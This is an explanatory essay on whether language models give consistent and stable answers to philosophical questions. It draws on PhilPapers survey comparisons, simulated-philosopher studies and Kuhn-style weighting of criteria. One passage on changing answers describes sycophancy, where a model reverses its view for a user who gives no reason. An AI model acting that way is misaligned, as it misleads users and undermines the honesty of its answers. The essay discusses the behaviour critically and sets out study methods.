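# Do Language Models Hold Consistent Philosophical Views? Evidence from Changed Standards, Wording and Context

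## What a consistent philosophical view would be

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants that run on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer philosophical questions about as readily as factual ones. Examples include whether people have free will and whether it is wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings. Informed people disagree about such philosophical questions and no agreed method settles them, so nobody can mark a model's answers against a key. Researchers can still check whether the answers are consistent with each other and whether they stay the same when nothing relevant has changed.

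Suppose a user asks a model whether morality is objective, and it replies that morality probably is, because cruelty for fun seems wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. This is moral realism, the view that some moral facts hold independently of people's attitudes. Another user asks which account of morality makes the fewest assumptions about what exists, and the model picks anti-realism, which denies that there are such facts. A third asks which account would best help people settle their disputes, and the model recommends treating morality as a kind of agreement. A careful philosopher might give all three replies, even though they seem to conflict, because the users asked for different things. But the model would be inconsistent if it called morality objective when that option came first in a list and denied it when the option came last. We need to tell these cases apart before we can ask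 whether the model has a view.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks a token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, though tiny differences in hardware arithmetic can still lead to different answers.

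Suppose a model is 60% likely to answer "yes" to a question and 40% likely to answer "no". A researcher who asks once can't see these probabilities from the one answer. Two runs will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A single reply is therefore weak evidence, and a careful researcher asks many times and reports how often the model gives each answer. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The software samples this reasoning too, so an early step in it can determine the answer.

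A model trained only to predict the next word will continue a Kantian's essay or a nihilist's diary with equal fluency. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant, largely by making some kinds of reply more probable and others less. Post-training gives the model a persona, the character in which it normally answers, and can also teach it a way of handling contested questions, such as laying out several positions and declining to choose. An even-handed reply may therefore reflect this training more than the lack of any leaning. The operator, the business that deploys the model, can then add a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user often cannot see. The same model will probably give different answers with the system prompt "You are a tutor at a Catholic school" than with "Do not give opinions on moral controversies."

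The answer format also affects the results. In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed answers. The results are easy to count, but the model can't answer "it depends" or "the question is confused" unless the researcher lists those options, so a model with almost no leaning can appear to have a firm one. Open answers leave room for qualification, but somebody has to read them and judge which position each one expresses, and a summary of the literature may express none. A model that picks "objective" from a list of two and then reaches no verdict in an open reply has not clearly contradicted itself, because a forced choice may only show which way it would lean if it had to choose.

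### When an answer should change

Framing is any feature of how a question is asked that gives no reason to answer it differently, such as the order of the options. A criterion is the standard the model should use to choose its answer, such as truth, simplicity, fit with intuition or usefulness. When a user asks which account of morality makes the fewest assumptions, the criterion is simplicity.

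If a researcher only rewords a question, the answer should stay the same. But it can be hard to tell whether the new wording means the same thing. For example, "Is morality objective?" and "Are some moral claims true?" could pass for paraphrases, but a relativist, who thinks that moral claims are true relative to a culture, can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second. An experiment should not count that pair of answers as a failure. Changes that clearly preserve the meaning, such as swapping the labels A and B, make for cleaner tests, although they cover only a small part of the ways real users vary their questions.

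A criterion change keeps the subject of a question but changes the standard for choosing among the answers. The answer may change too, depending on how the rival views compare on the new standard. This answer should be compared with the model's all-things-considered answer, which the model gives when the question sets no single criterion and leaves it to weigh everything. A model can call anti-realism the simplest theory and still favor realism overall if it thinks simplicity counts for less than fit with firm moral intuitions. It would be inconsistent only if it also held that simplicity is the sole guide to truth. Asking which view is true is close to asking for the all-things-considered answer, since simplicity and fit with intuition can be evidence of truth. Usefulness is mostly not such evidence, because a false belief may still calm people down.

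New evidence or argument is a different case, because it bears on the original question by the original standard. Suppose a user argues that natural selection would have given people the same moral feelings whether or not there were any moral facts, so the feelings are poor evidence for the facts. A model that had based its moral realism on those feelings ought to lose some confidence or explain where the argument goes wrong. If the user writes only "Are you sure? I don't agree", the model has learned almost nothing about morality, and reversing its answer would be sycophancy, which means changing an answer to suit a user who has given no good reason to change it. But refusing to change an answer is not a virtue in itself, since a model can do that without considering the argument at all.

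Real prompts often mix these things. In "As a scientist, would you say that morality is objective?", the opening phrase might be incidental, a request to use the standards of scientific evidence, or a hint about the reply the user would like. A researcher has to say which reading is right before calling a changed answer a fault, and sometimes more than one is reasonable.

Consistency means giving compatible answers to questions that are equivalent or logically linked. A model that affirms that every moral claim is false and then affirms that slavery is wrong seems inconsistent unless the two answers can be reconciled. Stability means giving the same answer to one question across repetitions and unrelated contexts. For example, a model might affirm free will in 98 runs out of 100, and do so just as often after a chat about recipes. A model can be stable but inconsistent if it gives the same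 contradictory pair of answers every time, or consistent within each conversation but unstable if it gives realist answers throughout one and anti-realist answers throughout the next.

Commitment requires more than both. A model is committed to a view if it keeps it unless given new reasons against it, draws consequences from it and acts on it. If a model is committed to the view that animal suffering matters, it should count that suffering when a user asks it to compare two designs for a farm, even if the user never mentions ethics. This resembles the dispositional account of belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes. On that account, to believe something is to be disposed to assent to it and to what one is shown to follow from it, to be surprised if it turns out false, and to rely on it in one's plans. The same entry gives a standard objection, that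 a Muscovite in 1937 may think Stalin's purges wrong and never let it show. Similarly, if a system prompt forbids a model from giving opinions, its silence doesn't show whether it is committed to a view. One can test for commitment in this sense without settling whether models have beliefs at all, which is one of several disputes about attitudes and agency that *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) surveys.

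### Steady standards for reasons

A model's epistemology, in the sense that matters for these experiments, is the set of standards it actually uses to judge what counts as a good reason, which may differ from those it professes when a user asks about method. A consistent epistemology applies the same standards in the same way across questions. Suppose a model rejects moral facts because science can explain everything people observe without them, then affirms that numbers exist independently of human minds without mentioning whether science needs them. It has dropped a standard between the two questions. The two verdicts might still be reconcilable, since physics uses numbers and arguably never uses moral facts, but the model has to be able to point to some such difference. The worrying pattern is applying a standard only when it supports the favoured conclusion.

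Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how exact the standards would have to be, with scientific theories as the example. Kuhn (1972), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, named five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. He thought that scientists share these criteria but that the criteria do not dictate a choice between theories, because each is imprecise and they conflict with one another.

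Kuhn's cases come from the history of science. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planets' motions where Ptolemy had put the earth, but his system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it drastically, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was clearly more consistent with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position on a given night took about as much computation in either, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of planetary motion, while Ptolemy needed two. Chemists could disagree even about which theory was more accurate. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. Supporters of the older phlogiston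 theory had hardly attempted that, but their theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Kuhn held that chemists could differ over which of these successes mattered more without breaking any of the shared criteria.

*Thomas Kuhn’s Theory of Rationality* puts the idea into a formula. Let v<sub>ji</sub>(t) be the mark between 0 and 1 that person j gives theory t on criterion i, and let m<sub>ji</sub> be the weight that j attaches to that criterion, where all weights are positive and add up to 1. On the simplifying assumption that the weights are constant, the person's overall score for the theory is

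y<sub>j</sub>(t) = m<sub>j1</sub>v<sub>j1</sub>(t) + m<sub>j2</sub>v<sub>j2</sub>(t) + … + m<sub>jn</sub>v<sub>jn</sub>(t)

and a rational person chooses the theory with the highest score. The letter j appears on the marks as well as on the weights. Two people can therefore disagree because they read "simple" differently or because they care about simplicity to different degrees, and both can be rational. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that the disagreement over readings reduces to the disagreement over weights: one can split simplicity into economy of mathematics and ease of computation, each of them clear enough, and then ask how much each should count.

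This latitude has a limit that is useful for testing models. As Okasha points out, if one theory beats another on every one of the criteria, no acceptable way of weighing them can favour the loser. So if a model ranks realism above anti-realism on every criterion it recognises and then comes down for anti-realism all things considered, something has gone wrong, and a researcher can know this without any opinion about the right weights. (The researcher does have to be sure that the list is complete, since the model might be relying on a criterion that nobody asked about.)

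Kuhn's argument also concerns differences between people. It does not obviously extend to one person who prefers Copernicus for his simplicity one day and Ptolemy for his fit with physics the next, having learned nothing new. Two models from different companies may well weigh intuition and simplicity differently without either being at fault, but Kuhn's argument does not excuse a single model whose weighting of them changes with the wording of the prompt. The exception is a near tie between two views, where small, harmless variations in sampling will change the answer. The problem then is less the switching than any reply that presents one view as clearly ahead.

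Okasha also raises a more serious worry than Kuhn's. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking while meeting four conditions that look mild. The rule must handle any combination of rankings, put one option above another if everybody does, order any two options solely by how people rank those two, and let no single person dictate the result. If we replace people with criteria and options with theories, the theorem seems to imply that no acceptable way to combine the criteria exists, whereas Kuhn thought there were many. Okasha favours a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, which is to use more information than rankings contain, such as how much simpler one theory is than another. The weighted sum above does this because it uses marks instead of ranks. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* defends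 Kuhn against Okasha by drawing on the subjective elements that Kuhn allowed into the choice. Whoever is right, a model's rankings under separate criteria will not generally determine what its all-things-considered answer ought to be. That also depends on how far ahead each view is and how much each criterion counts.

### Belief, confidence and acceptance

Some apparent changes of mind come from confusing different attitudes to a claim. To believe a claim is, roughly, to take it to be true. Confidence comes in degrees, which philosophers put on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and it can differ from belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find it natural to say that the holder of one ticket in a huge fair lottery does not believe the ticket will lose, despite being 99.99% confident that it will. The share of runs in which a model answers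 yes need not match the model's confidence either, since a model might answer yes in 60% of runs and report near certainty in every one.

Acceptance is more a policy than a state of conviction. The philosopher L. J. Cohen, quoted in *Mind and Supermind*, defined accepting a claim as adopting a policy of including it among one's premises for deciding what to do or think in a particular context. Acceptance is also central to Bas van Fraassen's account of science. In his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it gets the observable facts right. A physicist can thus build a career on a theory of unobservable particles without believing that the particles exist. Conversely, somebody who believes that a ladder is stable may decline to accept that claim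 until they have checked, because a fall could injure them. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. If a model assumes utilitarianism at a user's request while drafting a hospital's triage policy, then rejects it in a seminar discussion an hour later, the two replies do not conflict, because the model accepted the theory only for the drafting.

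## Philosophy surveys answered by models

The most direct way to find out which philosophical positions a model expresses is to give it a questionnaire. Several people have used the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked others in their profession for their views. The results show how informed people divide on each question, though not which answers are correct. We can use them to see where models are more united than philosophers or lean the other way.

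### How philosophers answered

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take their survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it in October and November 2020. About four in five of those invited held regular posts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Ireland or New Zealand, and the rest worked elsewhere but published in English. The survey had 100 questions, each a short label followed by rival positions, such as physicalism or non-physicalism about the mind. Everyone got the 40 main questions and a random ten of the 60 more specialised ones, and could also answer the rest.

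Respondents could accept a view or lean toward it, judge each option separately, endorse several, write in an alternative, or say that they did not know the issue well enough. The headline percentages combine accepting and leaning, so the 62.1% for moral realism includes people who only lean toward it. On normative ethics, which asks what makes actions right or wrong, about 15% endorsed more than one theory.

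The sample is clearly slanted toward the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking universities. Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,430 placed themselves in that tradition. Bourget and Chalmers also left out questions from non-Western traditions because they could not find any that suited multiple choice and would be familiar to most respondents.

Thirty of the questions repeated a 2009 survey, which allowed a comparison over eleven years across similar departments. Bourget and Chalmers measured how much each view gained or lost relative to the other options on its question. The largest change was a loss of 7.5 points for invariantism, the view that what counts as knowing something does not vary with context. Most changes were much smaller, and among people who answered both times, most views moved by less than two points. These are net figures, which would not change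 if ten philosophers turned realist while ten others turned anti-realist. Still, they fit the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds.

### How models answered

In an informal exercise in early 2026, several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, GPT-4o and Grok 3, took the survey five times each at the default temperature. On some questions, all the models gave the same answer in every run. All of them accepted a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience), which 72.8% of philosophers accept. All of them would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one, and none would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Among philosophers, 63.4% would divert the trolley and 56.0% would refuse to push the man.

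On other questions, the models favoured one answer much more heavily than philosophers do. Pooled across models and runs, 90% of the answers affirmed that there is a hard problem of consciousness, compared with 62% of philosophers. The hard problem is the special difficulty of explaining why physical processes come with experience. Similarly, 83% of the answers favoured revising race categories, compared with 32% of philosophers. More philosophers would abolish the categories than revise them.

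The models also mostly rejected the philosophers' more popular answer to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Among philosophers, 39.0% favour taking both boxes and 31.2% favour taking only the closed one. The models mostly chose only the closed box, and Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2 did so every time.

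Five runs are better than one, but they give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives an answer. A model that gives an answer 80% of the time will still give it in all five runs in about a third of such tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some answers varied even in this small sample. GPT-4o, for example, turned down immortality in four of the five runs. The pooled percentages also need some care, since five runs of one model share the same training and are not equivalent to five separate respondents.

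*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a better measure of repeatability, using a different questionnaire. Its eight models all gave the same verdict on 53 of 119 positions. Two runs of the same model chose different options 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. When two models have each answered only once, much of the apparent difference between them may therefore be variation that would also appear between two runs of either model.

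David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, also gave the PhilPapers questions to various models. According to the university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that most models often agree with one another even where philosophers tend to disagree. This surprised him, because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models favoured reasons over value as the most fundamental normative concept, while more philosophers pick value (37.4%) than reasons (25.4%). Freeborn also noticed that the models' positions tend to match two clusters of belief, "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist". The first holds that good reasoning means updating probabilities on evidence, and the second is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

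He found that the models also differ from philosophers in preferring veganism or vegetarianism to omnivorism. Omnivorism is the most popular answer among philosophers, at 48.0%, but vegetarianism (26.5%) and veganism (18.4%) together are nearly as popular. If models reliably reject omnivorism, they differ from philosophers mainly in agreeing with one another.

An older run, from January 2025, shows individual answers in more detail. Five models, all since replaced by newer ones, answered the survey's main questions. The prompt asked how they would answer "if you had opinions on them". The table compares their choices with the philosophers' answers. Physicalism is the view that the mind is wholly physical, and compatibilism holds that people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do. On the psychological view of personal identity, a person survives through continuity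 of memory, character and the like. Of the three moral theories, consequentialism judges actions by their results, deontology by duties, and virtue ethics by the character they express.

| Question | Philosophers, 2020 | Models, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethics | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% | Realism from all five |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2%, libertarianism 18.8%, no free will 11.2% | Compatibilism from all five |
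| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1% | Physicalism from all five |
| Personal identity | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9% | Psychological view from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% | Virtue ethics from GPT-4o and Claude, deontology from DeepSeek-R1, consequentialism from Grok, a mixture from Gemini |
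| Eating animals | Omnivorism 48.0%, vegetarianism 26.5%, veganism 18.4% | Veganism from GPT-4o, vegetarianism from Claude, omnivorism from Gemini and Grok |

The models agreed on questions where philosophers clearly favour one answer but split on normative ethics, where philosophers have no clear favourite. They also disagreed about eating animals, so the preference that Freeborn found does not hold for every model. Five votes for moral realism are limited evidence. A user later described an exchange in which GPT-5 defended realism and Claude Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism, but this is only an anecdote.

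The words "if you had opinions" probably helped get answers from models whose post-training discourages them from taking sides. But they also let a model comply by inventing a character with opinions, or by guessing what a sensible respondent would say, without endorsing the answer. The run is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would have answered the question without those words.

In the January 2025 run, GPT-4o chose to push the man off the footbridge, reasoning that minimising harm mattered more than the wrong of causing it directly. In the 2026 exercise it never chose to push in five runs. The different prompt might explain the reversal, or the first answer might have been unusual. OpenAI also revised GPT-4o more than once under that name, and a single answer from 2025 isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

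### Why agreement is weak evidence of a worked-out view

When ten people think about a question separately and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is well supported. Agreement among models is much weaker evidence, because companies train them on heavily overlapping text and then teach them similar habits as assistants. Suppose 60% of the relevant text favours compatibilism. A model that reproduced that proportion would choose compatibilism in 60% of its runs, but anything that makes models favour their most likely answer, such as a low temperature, pushes the share toward 100%. Ten such models would agree almost completely without weighing any arguments about free will.

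The models depart from professional opinion on Newcomb's problem and on reasons and value, so this can't be the whole explanation if the text resembles that opinion. But models learn from much more than academic philosophy, and the balance of views on the internet may be quite different. Post-training can also add leanings. Freeborn suggests training data and system prompts as possible causes, and he is cautious about calling the answers beliefs. None of this makes the shared answers wrong. A student may get physicalism from a textbook and later work out a good defence of it, but we can't tell from the agreement whether a model has done anything similar.

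Answers to linked questions are more informative, and some of those in the January 2025 run are hard to reconcile. Grok-2 chose consequentialism, which it described as "maximizing good results", but declined to push one man to save five because ethical intuition often opposes it. Consequentialists usually have to explain away intuitions of this kind. A rule consequentialist could also decline to push, since they judge an action by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and those rules might forbid killing bystanders. But Grok-2's explanation did not mention rules or results.

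GPT-4o chose the psychological view of personal identity, then answered that a person who goes through a teletransporter dies. The machine in this thought experiment makes a new body out of new matter, with all of the traveller's memories and traits, so the traveller survives on a simple psychological view. GPT-4o called the new body a replica. A philosopher could reconcile these answers too, by requiring that memories and traits continue through their normal cause, a living brain. One would have to ask GPT-4o about that requirement and check whether its answers to other cases follow it, such as one in which surgeons replace a patient's damaged brain piece by piece.

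Such pairs don't prove that a model's views are inconsistent. One-line explanations leave out a lot, and philosophers who fill in a survey quickly may also give answers they would struggle to reconcile. But a model can evidently list respectable positions without showing how they fit together.

### Models in the place of particular people

Some researchers have asked models to answer as particular people and then compared the answers with what those people said. This tests how well a model knows which views go together and how much people vary, rather than its own leanings. A model might use the same knowledge to give consistent answers when answering for itself, without holding any of the views.

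Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the profiles of 277 philosophers and asked the models to answer the PhilPapers questions as each philosopher would. The profiles included the philosophers' specialisms, interests, and where and when they earned their doctorates. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four smaller open models. Shi and Haupt converted the answers to a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and compared them with 5,281 answers from the philosophers themselves.

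The simulated philosophers agreed with each other more than the real ones did. The variance of the answers to a question, which measures how far they spread around their mean, averaged 0.062 among the real philosophers, 0.043 among those simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.026 among those simulated by GPT-5.1. On ten questions, all of Claude's simulated philosophers gave the same answer. The models were best at predicting answers about which groups have conscious members and worst at predicting whether a philosopher would choose immortality.

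When the simulated philosophers did differ, their specialisms predicted their views too strongly. In the full PhilPapers Survey, the strongest correlation that Shi and Haupt report between a feature of a philosopher's profile and a position is 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. GPT-5.1's answers had a correlation of 0.93 between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding that personal identity is biological. The fairer comparison is with the 277 real philosophers being simulated, whose highest correlation was 0.57, because small samples produce larger correlations by chance. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the average gap was almost 69 points.

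Part of this follows from the design, because Shi and Haupt set the temperature to zero, so each profile got the model's most likely answer. Two philosophers with similar profiles may disagree, but the most likely answer for each will be the same. A specialism that raises the chance of a view from 45% to 55% also changes the most likely answer from no to yes, which turns a weak tendency into a perfect correlation. A model could therefore represent the real proportions fairly accurately and still produce a population that is too uniform and too neatly sorted. Shi and Haupt leave the effect of higher temperatures to later work. The link between the philosophy of biology and a biological view of identity is harder to explain this way, since they report no significant effect of that specialism in the full survey. The models seem to have matched the word "biology" to the word "biological".

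Shi and Haupt also examined how answers to different questions correlate. Among real philosophers, for example, physicalists tend to be atheists (a correlation of about 0.52), but views otherwise vary along many fairly independent lines. They used principal component analysis, which finds groups of answers that vary together. The top six groups accounted for 22.4% of the variation among the real philosophers and 28% to 34% among the simulated ones. For GPT-4o and Claude, the main group consisted largely of questions about mind and consciousness or, in Claude's case, arguments for God, whereas the philosophers' main group also included logic and metaphysics.

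Shi and Haupt suggest that models rely on associations between words rather than on coherent philosophical reasoning. The groupings alone don't establish this, because questions about consciousness are related by logic as well as by vocabulary. For example, anyone who accepts dualism about consciousness has a reason to reject physicalism about the mind.

They also tried to fix the problem by training Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, to prefer philosophers' real answers to the opposite ones. The correlations between its answers to different questions then had a more human-like spread, but it had not learned how many people hold each view. On 15 questions, it now gave the same answer for every philosopher.

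Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a more favourable verdict with an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They had it impersonate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements concerned scientific realism and rivals such as instrumentalism. Scientific realists hold that successful science gives a roughly true account of the world, including the parts nobody can observe, while instrumentalists treat theories as tools for prediction. The prompts gave only background, such as field and years of research, for the physicists, but they named each philosopher's position in the debate, which made the philosophers much easier to impersonate.

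The imitations' average ratings were close to the human averages, differing across the 30 statements by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The gap for physicists was 0.3 points on "Electrons exist" and 24.6 on a statement that general relativity is only a useful tool. The imitations also reproduced physicists' tendency to be more realist than philosophers of science, though they understated both groups' realism.

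However, averages don't show how much ratings vary within a group. If half of a group rates a statement 0 and the other half rates it 100, the average is the same as if everybody had said 50. The models' ratings typically formed a bell shape around the middle of their range, while the human ratings were either spread fairly evenly or concentrated toward one end. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also say that the match for individuals can be limited. Their data therefore agree with Shi and Haupt's on variety, and the two papers sound opposed mainly because one emphasises averages and the other emphasises differences between people.

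Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the models more coherent than the humans, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers. Their coherence score is highest when a respondent's ratings vary little after the instrumentalist statements are reverse-scored. But someone who answered 50 to every statement would get the maximum score, so the measure can reward neutral answers as well as a firm position. The models' ratings avoided the extremes, which may explain at least some of their extra coherence.

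### What one prompt leaves open

The survey's questions could have been asked in other ways, and seemingly technical choices can change the results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested this with the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, in three languages across five countries. Results differed significantly depending on whether a model answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first, and on whether the software always took the most likely token or sampled. Depending on the set-up, a researcher could overestimate or underestimate how similar a model's values are to people's. The questions were about values rather than metaphysics, but nothing suggests that philosophical answers are unaffected by these choices, and repeating one prompt five times at one temperature can't reveal such effects.

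Asking many questions at once also makes consistency harder to judge. GPT-3.5-turbo had to return all 30 ratings in a single string, so it produced each rating with the earlier ones in its context. A model can make its later answers in such a list fit its earlier ones and still give incompatible answers to the same questions in separate conversations. Human respondents can look back at their answers too, but they keep their memories and convictions after the survey, whereas a model starting a new conversation usually has only its training and the new prompt.

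The answer options also leave the reason for a choice unclear. A model that picks moral realism in every run may be reporting the view it judges best supported or the view it expects most philosophers to hold. Both would produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires asking the model for each separately.

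## Changing the standard by which a model must choose

A questionnaire usually doesn't specify what kind of answer the researcher wants, so the model has to infer it. A user can instead state the standard, for example by asking for the view best supported by the evidence or the view an average philosopher would give. In the second half of 2025, one experimenter did this informally with the very broad question of whether anything matters, and published about 20 to 30 exchanges. The models included Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro, Olmo 3 32B Think and Dolphin Mistral 24B, and each prompt started a new chat.

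### Does anything matter?

When asked only "Does anything matter?", the models gave nihilist or existentialist answers. Nihilists believe that nothing matters, while existentialists typically believe that the universe has no built-in meaning and people have to make their own. The experimenter also wrote longer prompts that called for impartial reasoning from evidence. In one, the model had to act as a rational, unbiased philosopher who reasons from first principles, questions their own assumptions and ignores other people's opinions unless they seem correct. It then had to start from "What matters the most?" and reach a conclusion about how to act. After such prompts, all the models tended to reply that some things do matter, basing this mainly on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness.

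The models reached the same conclusion when the experimenter asked them to argue for nihilism or moral relativism, to argue that some things matter, and then to judge which view was more solid. The order of the arguments did not seem to be the main cause of the verdict. When asked about the foundations of ethics, with deontology, consequentialism, virtue ethics and nihilism as options, the models favoured consequentialism. A few times, the experimenter asked instead how an average philosopher would reply. Those answers seemed to focus less on pleasure and pain and to give more weight to virtue and justice.

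The average-philosopher answers are the easiest to reconcile with the rest, because the question is about philosophers rather than about what matters. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, virtue ethics was slightly more popular than either of its main rivals, so a model that favours consequentialism should give a less consequentialist answer when it answers as the average philosopher. It may not describe living philosophers accurately, however. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera point out that language models are mostly retrospective, in that their outputs reflect the views in their training text, and much of the philosophy in that text is by or about people who died long ago.

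It is harder to say whether the short and long versions of the main question got conflicting answers. "Matter" can mean mattering to the universe or mattering to somebody. An existentialist reply that the universe is indifferent to us is compatible with the claim that suffering matters to those who suffer, but a flat "no, nothing matters" contradicts that claim if both answers use the word in the same sense. The long prompts might also have changed the standard less than it seems. Somebody who asks whether anything matters presumably already wants a true answer, so telling the model to be rational and impartial may only make it think harder about the same question. The short answer would then be a hasty one that the model corrects on reflection, which is a milder fault than holding both views at once.

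### Competing explanations of the answers

The experimenter considered post-training as one possible explanation for the models' answers to the longer prompts. Companies train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, which might favour "suffering matters" over "nothing matters" because it sounds kinder. But the experimenter noted that the same models gave bleak answers to the short question and wrote long defences of nihilism on request. Dolphin Mistral also gave much the same answers as the others, although its post-training is permissive enough that it will explain how to build a bomb. These results are some evidence against the explanation, but they don't rule it out. Dolphin Mistral is still a trained assistant, and post-training could affect a model's considered advice much more than its reply to a question of three or four words. The experimenter accepted that a proper check would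 need models with no post-training.

Words like "rational" and "evidence" may also push models toward consequentialism, moral realism, or what effective altruists write online. (David Freeborn noticed an effective altruist cluster in models' survey answers too.) Perplexity's Deep Research tool, which searches the web, cited effective altruist sources on reducing suffering. The experimenter replied that telling models to be rational could just as well lead them to Kant, who based ethics on reason, and that some shorter prompts without the instructions about reasoning drew similar answers. But those shorter prompts asked the model to take the perspective of an observer of the universe. Such an observer sees how well or badly everyone's life is going but has no promises to keep or children to raise, so the perspective favours theories about total welfare.

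The models might also be repeating whatever their training text most often contains on the subject. The experimenter rejected this because such a model would give existentialist answers to long prompts as well as short ones. That objection works only if the same text is the most likely continuation of both kinds of prompt. But the writing that follows a call for careful, impartial reasoning is quite different from the writing that follows "Does anything matter?" on its own. So the models might still be repeating whatever most often follows each kind of prompt in their training text.

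The experimenter found it most plausible that the models reason, at least partly, from how the world works. They start from the fact that some animals are conscious and feel pleasure and pain, and infer that a world of healthy, happy creatures is better than one in which the same creatures are in agony. But nihilists accept all the facts about pain and deny that those facts make anything good or bad, so a model can't settle the dispute with more biology alone. A model might have a good argument for inferring value from these facts, but reaching the popular conclusion doesn't show that it has one.

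The wording of the prompts also made a positive conclusion more likely, because a model that must conclude how to act can't easily conclude that nothing is worth doing. The experimenter had Gemini 3 Pro write one prompt designed to elicit unbiased reasoning. That prompt required the model to doubt everything at first and consider nihilism seriously, but also to settle on a "Core Value Axiom" and turn it into an instruction for an intelligent agent. The prompt's examples of such axioms included both minimising suffering and "Nothing".

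There were so few exchanges, spread over several models and many different prompts, that most combinations can have had only one or two runs, so some of the differences might be due to sampling. The experimenter was the only judge of the answers and suggested that philosophers or another model should judge them instead. The long prompts also differed from the short one in several ways, including length, the role assigned to the model and the amount of reasoning required. The results therefore show that a model can give very different answers about what matters, but not that the change of standard caused the difference.

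### How different answers can fit together

An invented example shows how a model could answer consistently under different standards. Suppose a model compares three views in metaethics. Error theorists hold that people use moral claims to state facts, but that these claims are never true because there are no moral facts. Naturalist realists hold that moral facts exist and are part of the natural world, like facts about health. Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on a procedure, such as what people would agree to under fair conditions. The model scores each view from 0 to 10 on three criteria.

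| View | Simplicity | Fit with moral experience | Practical guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error theory | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Naturalist realism | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Constructivism | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Each of the three views ranks first on a different criterion, so users who name different criteria should get different answers, all of which follow from the same table.

The all-things-considered answer depends on how the model weights the standards, as in the formula for Kuhn's account of theory choice. Suppose the model gives simplicity and fit with experience a weight of 0.4 each and practical guidance 0.2. The score for error theory is 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.8. Naturalist realism gets 6.4 and constructivism 6.0, so realism scores highest. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, in the same order, the scores are 3.4, 6.3 and 6.8, and constructivism scores highest.

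Let g be the weight on practical guidance, so that the weights on simplicity and experience add up to 1 − g. Realism scores one mark more than constructivism on each of those two criteria and two marks fewer on guidance, so its lead is (1 − g) − 2g = 1 − 3g. Realism therefore beats constructivism whenever guidance has less than a third of the weight, however the model divides the rest between simplicity and experience. Error theory can also win, but only if simplicity gets around 0.6 of the total weight.

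The purpose of a question can justify a change in the weights. For a school that wants a framework for teaching children to settle disputes, practical guidance matters, and giving it a weight of 0.5 would be sensible. If a user asks which view is true, that weight should be close to zero. With these marks, constructivism then can't win, and the contest is between realism and error theory. But suppose two users ask for the best view overall in slightly different words, and the model gives guidance a weight of 0.2 in one chat and 0.5 in the other. The model has changed its standard without a reason, and its two verdicts are inconsistent even though each follows from the weights used.

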